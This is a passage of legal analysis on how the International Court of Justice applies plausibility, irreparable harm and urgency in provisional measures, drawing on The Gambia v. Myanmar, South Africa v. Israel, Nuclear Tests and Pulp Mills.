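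The Court answered in paragraph 56 of the order that, because provisional measures are meant to protect rights until the final decision, the gravity of the allegations did not require it to determine at this stage whether genocidal intent existed. It found that the facts it had described were enough to make plausible both the right of the Rohingya to be protected from genocide and The Gambia's right to seek Myanmar's compliance with the convention.

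The Court did not fully answer Myanmar's argument. Myanmar had asked for evidence that made genocidal intent plausible, but the Court declined to decide whether the intent existed. It left open whether an applicant needs any evidence of intent. One can read the order as a lenient form of the breach reading, since the Mission's reports did contain such evidence. One can also read it as requiring only that the Rohingya were a protected group and that somebody had subjected them to acts of the kind the convention lists.

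On either view, the Court was less demanding in 2020 than in 2017, when Ukraine's claim about terrorist financing failed for lack of evidence of intention, knowledge or purpose. The Mission's work may explain the difference, because this UN body had already drawn the inference that The Gambia wanted the judges to find plausible.

Two judges who voted for the order were uneasy about its treatment of plausibility. Vice-President Xue had serious reservations about whether the case was plausible under the Genocide Convention. She thought the material showed appalling abuses and the long ill-treatment of a minority, rather than genocide. Judge ad hoc Kress, whom Myanmar had appointed, thought the Court had applied a low standard to genocidal intent.

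### The four measures

About 600,000 Rohingya were still in Rakhine State in September 2019, and the Mission had concluded that they remained "at serious risk of genocide". Myanmar pointed to its plans for bringing refugees home and reconciling the communities. The Court did not think these steps were enough to remove the danger. On 23 January 2020 it ordered Myanmar, unanimously on each point, to:

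1. take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya in its territory, namely killing, serious bodily or mental harm, living conditions meant to destroy the group, and measures intended to prevent births;
2. ensure that its military, and any armed groups or people under its direction or influence, did not commit genocide or conspire in, incite, attempt or assist it;
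3. prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation;
4. report to the Court within four months, and then every six months until the final decision.

The Gambia had also asked the Court to give UN investigators access to Myanmar and to forbid both sides from aggravating the dispute. The Court considered neither measure necessary.

Myanmar already had to do everything in the first two measures, because the Genocide Convention required it. The new burdens were keeping evidence and writing reports. This makes the low threshold easier to defend, because Myanmar could not claim a lawful interest in any of the acts that the order covered. (Part VIII of the 2026 judgment deals with whether Myanmar obeyed.)

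### Proof in 2026

The Court confirmed its jurisdiction in July 2022 by fifteen votes to one, and held the final hearings in January 2026. It heard witnesses and experts as well as lawyers, according to *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN set up to collect evidence for use in court. The 2020 order has 86 paragraphs, while the judgment of 19 November 2026 has 646, of which 151 examine the factual evidence, much of it village by village.

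In paragraph 80 the Court kept the "fully conclusive" standard of proof from its earlier Bosnia and Croatia cases, although Judge Charlesworth had invited it to reconsider. Marko Milanovic explains in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the certainty required depends on how serious the accusation is. He sees no practical difference between the Court's standard and proof beyond reasonable doubt, a phrase the Court had avoided because it is associated with criminal trials. The gravity of the accusation therefore raised the standard of proof on the merits, although it had not raised the threshold for provisional measures in 2020.

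The Court treated the two UN bodies differently. The Fact-Finding Mission had applied the standard of reasonable grounds to believe, which had been enough for plausibility but now gave the Court reason for some caution. The Court still found the Mission's methods rigorous and, on the whole, considered its reports more credible than similar sources it had relied on before. The IIMM collected evidence to the criminal standard, and the Court gave its reports considerable weight.

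According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, the Court found that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and that the operations partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages. The Gambia had alleged four of the five kinds of genocidal act in the convention, but the Court found that it had not conclusively proved one of them, the imposition of measures intended to prevent births. The Court had ordered Myanmar to prevent that act in 2020, so part of what it had protected then remained unproved even though The Gambia won the case.

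### The only reasonable inference

*The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) separates three issues that people often confuse when debating proof of genocide: how certain the judges must be, what they may infer from conduct, and whether intent means purpose or only knowledge. The second issue was decisive in this case. Unless there is convincing proof of a general plan, the Court applies its "only reasonable inference" test. In the Bosnian case only the Srebrenica massacre met that test, and in the Croatian case nothing did.

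The Court first collected the factors that pointed towards an intent to destroy the group:

- the context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forcible displacement;
- the selection of Rohingya villages and victims, and the resettlement of other communities on land where Rohingya villages had stood;
- sexual violence and attacks on children, which the Court regarded as violating the foundations of the group;
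- the systematic nature and the scale of the operations.

The Court then set out the "only reasonable inference" test (paragraphs 438 to 443) and considered whether anything else could explain the conduct (paragraphs 444 to 468). Myanmar's main alternative explanation was counter-insurgency. The Court accepted that the armed group had attacked police and army posts, but it found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". According to Milanovic, the soldiers already had most of the victims in their power when they killed or abused them, so the violence was hard to explain as fighting.

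The Court also clarified that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but need not be the only intent. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, reports that the judges agreed on this but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Suppose a general wants to clear a province and also to destroy the people who live there. Proof of the first aim does not disprove the second. It helps the respondent only if the aim of clearing the province could reasonably account for everything the soldiers did, including killing people who were already leaving. Klamberg argues that courts need a method for checking whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

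By nine votes to six, the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces had intended to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population. According to the same guide, the Court also held that Myanmar had breached its duty to prevent genocide (nine to six), failed to punish those responsible (eleven to four) and not passed the laws that the convention requires (fourteen to one). The Gambia lost on one point, as the Court found by fourteen votes to one that there had been no direct and public incitement of private persons to commit genocide. The Court gave Myanmar two years to report on restitution and compensation.

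### The joint dissent

Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and Judge ad hoc Kress wrote a joint dissenting opinion. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations of human rights. But they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment could each reasonably explain the soldiers' conduct, so the evidence did not meet the only-reasonable-inference test.

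In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), written on the day of the judgment, Milanovic points out that the dissenters thought genocidal intent would not be the only reasonable inference even if every fact in the UN reports were proved. More investigation of the same events would probably not have changed their votes, unless it had produced direct evidence of a plan.

They also accused the majority of keeping the old tests in name but applying them more loosely, making genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, make a similar criticism and doubt that blurring this distinction will necessarily strengthen the convention's protections. Milanovic agrees that the Court assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before, but considers the majority's approach legitimate overall.

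One reason for the change may be the kind of evidence available. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the Court could build on the judgments of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and it had an incentive to stay consistent with them. No such tribunal had tried Myanmar's commanders, so the judges had to draw more of the inferences themselves. If they had insisted on the same kind of evidence as before, a state could have benefited because no court had ever tried its generals. Still, the dissenters have a point about consistency. Judgments about what is reasonable depend partly on the judges' temperament, and every judge in this case who had also sat in the Bosnian and Croatian cases dissented.

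### The two stages compared

| | Order of 23 January 2020 | Judgment of 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Fact-Finding Mission reports, General Assembly resolutions, Myanmar's statements at the hearings | Witnesses and experts, reports of the Mission and the IIMM, detailed evidence on individual villages |
| Question asked | Are the rights claimed plausible, and at real and imminent risk? | Did Myanmar commit genocide in 2016 and 2017? |
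| Standard | Rights "at least plausible", with no finding on whether genocidal intent existed | "Fully conclusive" evidence, with genocidal intent as the only reasonable inference |
| Result | Plausible; four measures, all unanimous | Genocide, by nine votes to six |

The votes of the seven judges who sat in both 2020 and 2026 show most clearly how far apart the two standards are. All seven voted for the provisional measures, but only President Iwasawa and Judge ad hoc Pillay, whom The Gambia had appointed, later found genocide. The other five joined the dissent, including Judge Abraham, whose 2006 opinion had led the Court to start testing plausibility. These votes are consistent, since a plausible claim can still fail on the merits.

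The judgment only partly vindicates the 2020 order, and so the plausibility test. The Court made the order to prevent new acts against the Rohingya who were still in Myanmar in 2020, while the judgment established what soldiers had done to the Rohingya in 2016 and 2017. That finding makes the fears of 2020 look more reasonable, because a state that has committed genocide once is an obvious danger to the survivors, but it does not establish how likely a second attack was when the Court made its order.

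Even if the two stages had concerned the same events, one success would be little evidence of how often plausible claims turn out to be true. Suppose one lawyer believes that 20 per cent of the claims that pass the plausibility test eventually succeed, and another believes that 60 per cent do. The Gambia's victory is three times as likely on the second view. But Ukraine's claim that the Genocide Convention protected it from invasion also passed the test, in 2022, and failed in 2024. That failure is twice as likely on the first view. Together, the two results are only one and a half times as likely on the second view as on the first, so they barely help to choose between the two estimates.

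Other features of the case make it hard to generalize from. Few applicants can present two years of reports by UN investigators at the first hearing, so the result is a poor guide to claims brought earlier or with less evidence. The outcome was also close, and if two judges in the majority had voted the other way, the Court would have found the same plausible claim unproven. Seven of the eight judges who had joined the case since 2020 found genocide, so the change in judges may have mattered as much as the new evidence.

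A proper measurement would also have to include the requests that the Court refuses, but if the Court rejects a claim as implausible and the applicant drops the case, nobody learns whether the claim was true. A low success rate would not in itself show that the test was bad, because a court that granted measures only to eventual winners would probably be refusing many applicants who needed them.

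### Can a state breach the duty to prevent when there is only a risk?

Article I of the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide. In its 2007 judgment in the Bosnian case, the Court held that the duty to prevent begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But it also held that a state that ignores such a risk is responsible for breaching the duty only if genocide then occurs.

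Milanovic identifies the duty to prevent as the 2026 judgment's one clear departure from the Court's earlier case law. *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026) explains that a state may now breach the duty when there is a serious risk that someone will commit genocide. The Court found that Myanmar had breached it by doing nothing to restrain the civilians who joined its soldiers' attacks. Since the Court also found that those soldiers were committing genocide, it has yet to apply the new rule to a case where there was a serious risk of genocide but none occurred.

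The older rule has a basis in general law, because the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility say that a state that must prevent an event breaches its obligation when the event occurs. The rule also gives judges something definite to look for. Without it, they have to decide how serious a past danger was even though the event never occurred, and a government might face a claim over every crisis it handled badly.

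On the other hand, if the duty starts when the risk does, it is odd that ignoring the risk has no legal consequence until people are dead. A safety inspector who never visits a dam has neglected the job whether or not the dam bursts. The older rule also made the duty hardest to enforce when enforcement could do the most good, because an applicant who sued early could not yet show a breach. The newer rule seems better suited to a duty of prevention, but the Court will have to say what makes a risk "serious", and there is no agreed probability for that either.

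A rule about risk does not necessarily lower the standard of proof, because the likelihood of harm is separate from how sure the Court must be of that likelihood. Judges could be fully convinced of a one in five chance of genocide because they had seen the orders, the troop movements and the broadcasts. If the Court still requires a high level of certainty, an applicant will need strong evidence of the danger, but not of a completed crime.

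This could change what applicants have to show when they ask for provisional measures. A state that accuses another of failing to prevent genocide does not need to show that the respondent has genocidal intent. It could rely on a finding that a group remains at serious risk, like the Mission's in 2019, and on signs that the respondent is doing too little about it. Someone's genocidal intent would still matter, because a risk of massacre is not necessarily a risk of genocide. But the Court would consider at both stages whether there was a serious risk, and the evidence that made such a claim plausible would be much closer to the evidence that could later prove it.

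## South Africa v. Israel: what the Court found plausible

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other armed groups attacked Israel from Gaza, killing more than 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israel responded with a large military operation by land, air and sea. On 29 December South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention. It had to argue its case about three months after the war began, while the fighting continued, whereas The Gambia had reports from two years of UN investigation at its first hearing. By the end of May 2024 the ICJ had issued three provisional measures orders, each stricter than the last.

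### The rights claimed

The ICJ's *Order of 26 January 2024* (2024) concerned the right of Palestinians in Gaza to be protected from genocide and related acts, such as incitement, and South Africa's right, as a party to the convention, to seek Israel's compliance. Neither state had entered a reservation to Article IX. Israel argued that no dispute yet existed, because South Africa had sued two days after Israel offered a meeting. The Court found that the two governments had already taken opposite positions in public, which was enough for prima facie jurisdiction.

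South Africa argued that these rights were plausible because they rested on a possible interpretation of the convention, which is the legal reading from *Belgium v. Senegal*. It also argued that the evidence showed a pattern of conduct and intention that made its claim of genocidal acts plausible. Israel replied that the Court had to look at the facts, including whether a breach was possible, and weigh Israel's right to defend its citizens. The Court never said which test it was applying.

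### The evidence the Court cited

The Court first found that the Palestinians appeared to be a protected group and that the more than two million in Gaza were a substantial part of it. It then turned to the war, relying on four kinds of material:

- figures from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA: 25,700 Palestinians killed, over 63,000 injured, over 360,000 homes destroyed or damaged and about 1.7 million people displaced, though the Court noted that independent verification was impossible;
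- accounts of hunger and disease from UN officials and the World Health Organization, which reported that 93 per cent of the population faced crisis levels of hunger;
- statements by three senior Israeli officials;
- warnings from UN human rights experts and a UN committee about dehumanising language.

Defence Minister Yoav Gallant had announced a "complete siege" of Gaza City and told troops that they were fighting "human animals". President Isaac Herzog had said that "an entire nation" was responsible, although he also said that Israel was following international law. Israel Katz, then energy minister, had written that civilians would get no water "until they leave the world". Israel said that such statements did not reflect government policy and that South Africa's use of them was misleading. It added that, according to its Attorney General, law enforcement authorities were examining several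 cases of possible incitement.

In paragraph 54, the ICJ found these facts sufficient to make "at least some of the rights claimed by South Africa" plausible, and named the two rights. It had mentioned earlier that genocide requires an intent to destroy a substantial part of a group, but it did not say whether Israel plausibly had that intent.

### Six measures, but no ceasefire

| What Israel had to do | Vote |
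|---|---|
| Take all measures within its power to prevent the acts listed in the convention's definition of genocide | 15–2 |
| Ensure immediately that its military did not commit them | 15–2 |
| Prevent and punish direct and public incitement to genocide | 16–1 |
| Enable urgently needed basic services and humanitarian aid | 16–1 |
| Prevent the destruction of evidence | 15–2 |
| Report to the Court within one month | 15–2 |

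In the first of its nine requests, South Africa asked that Israel "immediately suspend its military operations in and against Gaza". The Court did not grant this request, and explained only that it could order measures other than those requested. Naledi Pandor, South Africa's foreign minister, said the order would not work without a ceasefire, according to Business Recorder's *World Court orders Israel to prevent acts of genocide*.

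The link condition is the most likely reason the Court refused to order Israel to suspend its military operations. When the Court ordered Russia to suspend its operations in 2022, it had found plausible a right not to be attacked on a false charge of genocide, and only stopping the attack could protect that right. In South Africa's case, the right was to be protected from genocide, and fighting Hamas does not in itself violate it. Israel had made a similar argument. Hamas was also not a party to the case, so the Court could not order it to stop fighting.

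### "Plausible genocide"

The Court applied the word "plausible" to rights, but many people took the order to mean that it had found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide. Prashad (2024), in *Gaza*, cited paragraph 54 for a finding of "plausible" evidence of genocide. Judge Bhandari also wrote about the plausibility of rights in his declaration, but the headline of *Indian Judge At ICJ Supports Order Against Israel* (2024), on the Indian legal news site LiveLaw, credited him with finding "Plausibility Of Genocide".

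Joan Donoghue, who had been President of the Court when it made the order, corrected the misreading in a BBC interview in April 2024. She said the Court had decided that the Palestinians had a plausible right to be protected from genocide and that South Africa could bring its claim, but had not decided that the claim of genocide was plausible.

Her correction is accurate about the wording of paragraph 54, but it does not explain why the Court cited so much evidence. Nobody disputed that the convention protects Palestinians, as it protects every national group. If the Court had meant only to confirm this, it would not have needed to cite death tolls or ministers' speeches. Völkerrechtsblog reports Marco Milanovic's remark that both sides agreed on the law of genocide, so the dispute about plausibility was really about facts. *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026) similarly says the Court "seemed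 to suggest" that the claims of genocide were plausible, but made no explicit finding on intent.

The finding must therefore imply something about Israel's conduct, but not necessarily that the army was plausibly committing genocide. The convention also forbids incitement and requires states to prevent and punish genocide. A judge could find it plausible that officials had incited genocide, or that the government was doing too little to prevent it, and still doubt that the military campaign was genocidal. The phrase "at least some of the rights" let judges with different views support the same conclusion. *Did the ICJ Act Ultra Vires?* (Polzin, 2025) says disagreement among the judges is very likely why the Court was vague about which obligations were at stake.

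### Four judges on genocidal intent

*Declaration of Judge Nolte* (2024) calls the plausibility of genocidal intent "indispensable" at the provisional measures stage. Nolte was not persuaded that South Africa had shown it for the military operation as such. He accepted that South Africa could not yet have the kind of UN reports that The Gambia had used. But he thought it should have dealt with the evidence pointing the other way, such as Israel's stated aim of destroying Hamas, its calls for civilians to evacuate, its orders not to target them and the aid it let in.

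Nolte voted for all six measures anyway, mainly because of the officials' statements. The statements were at least ambiguous about whether they meant Hamas or all Palestinians in Gaza, and South Africa had evidence, which Israel did not contradict, that soldiers had repeated inflammatory parts of them. Nolte thought the statements might contribute to a serious risk of genocidal acts, which Israel had a duty to prevent. He therefore found the claims about incitement and prevention plausible, and only the claim about the military operation implausible. An article in the magazine JUSTICE overlooks this distinction when it accuses him of supporting measures that his own analysis had ruled out.

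Judge Bhandari put more weight on Israel's military campaign itself. In *Declaration of Judge Bhandari* (2024), he wrote that its widespread nature and the resulting deaths, destruction and humanitarian need were "by themselves capable of supporting a plausibility finding". He stressed that the Court was not deciding whether genocidal intent existed. His approach allows early interim protection, but it might also make rights under the Genocide Convention plausible in almost any very destructive war.

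Judge Sebutinde voted against every measure. According to *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sebutinde* (2024), the conflict was political and the Court could not settle it. At this stage she required only some indicators of genocidal intent, not proof that it was the only possible inference, and she found none. In her view, Israel's targeting of military objectives, its warnings to civilians and its help with aid negated this intent, and South Africa had taken officials' words out of context. She also thought the first three measures merely repeated Israel's duties under the convention, and that the duty to enable aid came from the laws of war, over which the Court had no jurisdiction.

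Aharon Barak, the judge ad hoc appointed by Israel, agreed that there was no plausible case of genocide. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Barak* (2024), he complained that the Court had relied on "scant evidence". He objected that the casualty figures came from a ministry under Hamas's control and did not separate civilians from fighters, that the UN officials had described suffering but not intent, and that Katz had no authority over the army. By contrast, he said, the investigators in Myanmar's case had conducted 400 interviews. Barak still voted for the measure on incitement, hoping to reduce tensions, and for the one on aid, citing his humanitarian convictions. His vote on aid is hard to reconcile with the link condition, because he regarded aid as a duty under the laws of war.

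Barak and Nolte both pointed to evidence that made a lawful purpose plausible. But a competing explanation can be plausible too, as Judge Owada's argument about the disputed wetland shows. The Court also rejected a similar argument from Myanmar in 2020. Nolte's stronger criticism is that South Africa did not address the possibility of a lawful purpose at all.

### March and May 2024: what counts as a change

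Under Article 76 of the Rules of Court, the ICJ can modify provisional measures if "some change in the situation" justifies it and the usual conditions for provisional measures are still met. On 12 February 2024 South Africa asked for more measures as Israel prepared to attack Rafah, in southern Gaza, but the Court decided four days later that the existing ones were enough. In observations published by Politicsweb, Israel later described the February request as an attempt to reopen what the Court had decided in January. South Africa made another request on 6 March.

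This time South Africa partly succeeded. In January the Court had spoken of a risk of famine. On 28 March, according to an ICJ press release, it found that "famine is setting in". It unanimously ordered Israel to ensure the delivery of aid "at scale" in full cooperation with the United Nations. By fifteen votes to one, it also ordered Israel to ensure that its military did not violate the Palestinians' rights under the convention, including by blocking aid. According to Polzin, five judges regretted that the Court had not explicitly ordered Israel to suspend its operations.

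It is debatable whether this was a change, because the Court had issued the January order to guard against further deterioration. In a declaration, one judge hesitated because people may think that a court that modifies its measures when conditions worsen has found that the respondent disobeyed the earlier order, which is a question for the merits. But if predicted harm could never count as a change, the Court could not respond when its first measures proved too weak.

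The third request, on 10 May, had a clearer basis, because Israel had begun a ground offensive in Rafah on 7 May. Over a million Palestinians had taken refuge there after Israeli evacuation orders elsewhere. Israel said its operations were limited and localised and that it was providing tents, food and field hospitals in a humanitarian area nearby. It also argued that ordering it to stop would mean abandoning 132 hostages. The ICJ's *Order of 24 May 2024* (2024) found that nearly 800,000 people had been displaced from Rafah by 18 May. It held that the offensive and the displacement had changed the situation and that the existing measures did not fully address the consequences.

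The Court ordered Israel to halt its offensive, keep the Rafah crossing open for aid, admit UN investigators of alleged genocide and submit another report. Lawyers still dispute what the order to halt the offensive means. The Court did not reassess plausibility in March or May because it saw "no reason to revisit" the January finding. It therefore relied on that finding, which was brief and left intent open, for increasingly restrictive measures.

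### What did Israel have to stop in Rafah?

The ICJ ordered Israel, by thirteen votes to two, to halt immediately "its military offensive, and any other action in the Rafah Governorate, which may" subject the Palestinians in Gaza to living conditions that could physically destroy the group in whole or in part. The order has two main interpretations.

- Full halt: Israel had to end the Rafah offensive altogether. The words after "which may" either apply only to "any other action" or explain why the offensive had to stop.
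- Conditional halt: Israel had to stop only operations that might produce those living conditions. The words after "which may" limit "offensive" as well.

Global Issues' *Gaza* (2024) reported that the Court had ordered Israel to end military operations in Rafah. The word "other" gives this reading some support, because it suggests that the Court considered the offensive itself one of the harmful actions. The commas around "and any other action in the Rafah Governorate" are less helpful, because they allow "which may" to refer directly to "offensive" but do not show whether those words limit it or merely describe it. Nicholson's *ICJ Issues Order in South Africa v. Israel* (2024) even quoted the clause without the first comma.

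Those who read the halt as conditional can point out that the Court did not adopt South Africa's simpler wording, which would have ordered Israel to "cease its military operations in the Gaza Strip, including in the Rafah Governorate". In his dissent, Barak wrote that the Court had again rejected the request for a halt throughout Gaza. Vice-President Sebutinde, also dissenting, wrote that Israel could continue fighting Hamas and rescuing hostages as long as it respected the convention and the Court's measures. Judges in the majority disagreed in their declarations, with Judge Tladi treating the clause as an order to end the Rafah offensive and Judges Nolte and Aurescu treating it as conditional.

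Suppose soldiers raid one building in Rafah to free hostages and leave the same night, without displacing anyone or interrupting aid. A full halt would probably forbid the raid if it was part of the offensive, whereas a conditional halt would allow it. Both interpretations could forbid clearing a district of 50,000 people who have nowhere safe to go. The clause covers operations that "may" create conditions that "could" destroy the group, so even a conditional halt might apply to much of a large offensive. But under a conditional halt, Israel would be the first to judge the effects of each operation, and the Court might not review that judgment for years.

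The Rafah clause also omits intent. The convention forbids "deliberately" inflicting living conditions "calculated" to destroy a group, but the clause depends only on possible effects. It could therefore forbid an operation that would not violate the convention. The January measures, by contrast, required Israel to prevent acts that were already unlawful.

A few words can make an order to stop very broad or quite narrow, and the wording also determines what an observer has to know to check compliance.

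| Wording | What has to stop | What an observer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend military operations (ordered against Russia in 2022, refused in January 2024) | All the operations described | Whether the operations continue |
| Do not commit genocidal acts (January 2024) | Only acts intended to destroy the group | What soldiers did and with what intent |
| Rafah clause as a full halt (May 2024) | The Rafah offensive and other harmful actions there | Whether the offensive continues, and the likely effects of other actions |
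| Rafah clause as a conditional halt (May 2024) | Operations that may create destructive living conditions | The likely effects of each operation |

A complete ban is the easiest to check but restricts the most lawful conduct. A ban based on intent restricts little or no lawful conduct, but observers may not be able to tell whether a state is obeying it until the case is over. The Rafah clause seems to have been a compromise between the two, and thirteen judges could vote for it without agreeing on what it meant.

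### Did the Court exceed its powers?

Polzin sees strong indications that it did. She notes that the January order mentions genocidal intent only once and the two later orders do not mention it at all. From this she infers that the Court was treating the Genocide Convention as a general duty to avoid humanitarian disasters in war. The laws of war govern that subject, and Article IX gives the Court no jurisdiction over them.

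Polzin's second argument is that the measures were unusually specific. In earlier cases about whether a state was committing or failing to prevent genocide, the Court had essentially repeated the duties in the Genocide Convention. In Israel's case it gave instructions about aid, a border crossing and a military offensive. Since provisional measures are binding, Israel could be responsible for disobeying these instructions even if no genocide occurred. Polzin thinks this would get around the rule from the 2007 Bosnian judgment that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. She concludes that the Court has begun to act as a "genocide prevention body", a role that states never gave it.

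The best defence of the orders starts with the Court's broad power under Article 41 to preserve the parties' rights. One way to commit genocide is to impose destructive living conditions, so measures on food, medicine and displacement are clearly linked to the right to be protected from it. Sebutinde considers general measures redundant because they repeat the Genocide Convention, while Polzin considers specific ones excessive because they go beyond it. If both are right, the Court could hardly order anything useful in a genocide case.

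Polzin's second argument has also weakened since she published it in August 2025, because the Court moved away from the 2007 rule in its judgment against Myanmar. In any case, the Mejlis ruling had already treated disobeying an order as a breach in its own right.

Her criticism of the reasoning is harder to answer. As she points out, the Court did not say whether Israel had plausibly learned of a serious risk of genocide, which would have been the natural basis for measures about prevention. Nolte came close to supplying that step in his declaration by connecting the officials' statements to such a risk, but he was writing only for himself. The Court probably had the power to make these orders but did not adequately explain why the evidence justified them, especially the halt in Rafah.

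### The case in December 2026

South Africa filed its full written argument in October 2024, and the Court extended Israel's deadline for a response into 2026. As of December 2026, the Court has not yet decided whether Israel violated the Genocide Convention.

If the case reaches the merits, South Africa will probably have to meet the same standard of proof as The Gambia did. An intent to destroy Hamas would not by itself rule out genocidal intent. But two armed forces were fighting each other in Gaza, so the judges may find a military explanation harder to exclude than in Myanmar, where the soldiers already had most of their victims in their power.

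## Irreparable harm and urgency: how likely and how soon

To obtain measures against Israel, South Africa had to show that its rights were plausible, and also that they were at risk of irreparable prejudice and that the risk was urgent. Applicants often fail on these last two conditions. Verfassungsblog notes that Belgium's request against Senegal and a later one by Nicaragua against Costa Rica failed on them after meeting the other three. The Court has varied a good deal in how likely and how imminent the harm must be.

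### What counts as irreparable and urgent

In recent orders, irreparable harm and urgency amount to a single test. Under the ICJ's order in *Embassy of Mexico in Quito (Mexico v. Ecuador)* (2024), a request is urgent if there is a "real and imminent risk" either that the rights in dispute will suffer irreparable prejudice before the final decision or that ignoring those rights "will entail irreparable consequences". The second alternative is useful when the damage goes beyond the right itself, as in *LaGrand*, where the United States had failed to respect a right to consular contact and the irreparable consequence was an execution.

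In both versions the relevant period runs until the final decision, which can be years away. A harm two years off may therefore count as imminent, although the Court has not always interpreted its test that way.

The prejudice must also affect a right at issue in the case. Large financial losses often do not qualify, either because a later judgment can order the respondent to pay or because the treaty does not protect the applicant's income. A right can also be irreparably harmed with little physical damage. For example, if police read and copy an embassy's confidential files, a later judgment cannot undo the disclosure.

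### Nuclear Tests: a possibility was enough

In May 1973 Australia asked the Court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. According to Australia, France had held a series of tests between 1966 and 1972, some with hydrogen bombs, and was planning more. It would not tell Australia when the next tests would be or how large. France refused to take part in the case. It wrote to the Court that it had excluded disputes about national defence when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

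The two governments disagreed about whether the fallout was dangerous. Australia said that earlier tests had left measurable radioactive material in food and in people, and that any injury would be irreparable. France had replied in a diplomatic note that Australia's National Radiation Advisory Committee had found no danger to the population's health in any of its reports from 1967 to 1972.

In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1973), the ICJ had reports by a UN scientific committee on radiation, covering 1958 to 1972. It considered it sufficient that the information before it "does not exclude the possibility that damage to Australia might be shown" to result from the fallout and to be irreparable. Without deciding who was right, the Court indicated by eight votes to six that France "should avoid" any nuclear test that would deposit radioactive fallout on Australia. It also asked both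 states not to aggravate the dispute.

This is about as low a standard of probability as a court can set, because scientists can rarely exclude a possibility altogether. Judge ad hoc Barwick, whom Australia had appointed, voted for the order on stricter grounds than the majority. He thought the UN reports gave reasonable grounds to conclude that more fallout was "likely to do harm" that compensation could not repair.

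The measure was narrower than Australia's request. Australia had wanted all atmospheric tests in the South Pacific to end, and had also complained about interference with ships and aircraft on the high seas. The Court protected only the right concerning fallout on Australian territory, so France could have held a test whose fallout went elsewhere.

Australia also claimed that any fallout that landed on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, even if nobody became ill. On that argument, harm to its sovereignty was almost certain, and only the medical damage was in doubt. The Court could have relied on this argument without addressing the dispute about health, but it based its reasoning on damage instead.

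### Pulp Mills: Argentina's request in 2006

Argentina asked the Court to stop a hazard that would develop much more slowly. Uruguay had authorised a Spanish company, ENCE, and a Finnish one, Botnia, to build pulp mills on the River Uruguay. A 1975 treaty between the two states requires each to notify and consult the other before carrying out works that could affect the river. Argentina claimed that Uruguay had skipped these steps and that the mills would pollute the water.

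Argentina had some evidence of danger. It said that 90 per cent of the fish production in the shared stretch of the river, over 4,500 tonnes a year, came from areas that the mills would affect. Uruguay's own environmental directorate had classified the projects as risking major environmental harm. An independent study for the International Finance Corporation, which was considering whether to finance the mills, had found serious unresolved issues. Argentina also said that Uruguay was allowing the ENCE mill to emit more than 12 times the average limit for similar plants in Canada.

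Uruguay replied that its impact assessments showed no risk of significant harm and that the mills would meet the European standards due in 2007. It also warned that a suspension could end both projects. They were the largest foreign investment in its history, and it expected them to add about 2 per cent to its gross domestic product.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006), the ICJ refused Argentina's request by fourteen votes to one, with only Judge ad hoc Vinuesa, whom Argentina had appointed, dissenting. The Court considered the building and running of the mills separately. It found nothing to show that the decision to authorise construction posed an imminent threat of irreparable damage. On the running of the mills, it held that Argentina had not provided evidence that any pollution would cause irreparable damage, and noted that a joint river commission was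 responsible for water quality. It added that the threat was not imminent, because one mill would not open before August 2007 and the other not before June 2008.

This last finding in effect took "imminent" to mean soon, which is hard to reconcile with the test the Court had set out a few paragraphs earlier, namely whether the harm could occur before the Court decided the case. Argentina had made this point when it argued that the opening of the mills was "imminent in judicial terms". The Court gave its judgment in April 2010, more than two and a half years after the Botnia mill was due to open.

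A practical argument supports that reading. The order left Argentina free to make a new request on new facts, and both sides would have had better evidence by the time a mill was ready to open. But stopping a nearly finished mill costs much more than stopping one early in construction, and a court may be more reluctant to do it.

The Court answered that Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks" of a later ruling against it. If the mills proved unlawful, the Court could order Uruguay to modify or dismantle them, so construction did not create a fait accompli. The Court was also not convinced that a breach of Argentina's right to prior consultation would be impossible to remedy at the merits stage.

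The 2010 judgment casts some doubt on this. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to notify and consult Argentina, but it treated that finding as a sufficient remedy and let the Botnia mill continue to operate. Argentina had wanted to be consulted while the site was still open to discussion, and a declaration four years later could not restore that opportunity.

### Pulp Mills: Uruguay's request in 2007

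Article 41 protects the rights of "either party", so a respondent can ask for measures too, as Uruguay did in November 2006. Argentine protesters were blocking the roads to the bridges between the two countries, one of which normally carried 91 per cent of Uruguay's exports to Argentina. Uruguay said the blockades would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in trade and tourism, and that the protesters wanted to force it to abandon the Botnia mill. Argentina answered that the roadblocks were sporadic and that trade and tourism had grown.

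In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2007), the ICJ also refused Uruguay's request over the roadblocks, again by fourteen votes to one. The only dissenter this time was Judge ad hoc Torres Bernárdez, whom Uruguay had appointed. The Court did not decide whether the roadblocks had damaged Uruguay's economy. The right at stake was Uruguay's claimed right under the 1975 treaty to build and run the mill. Construction was progressing well, and Uruguay had issued two more authorisations since the summer of 2006. The Court was therefore not convinced that the roadblocks threatened irreparable harm to that right, or that any such threat was imminent.

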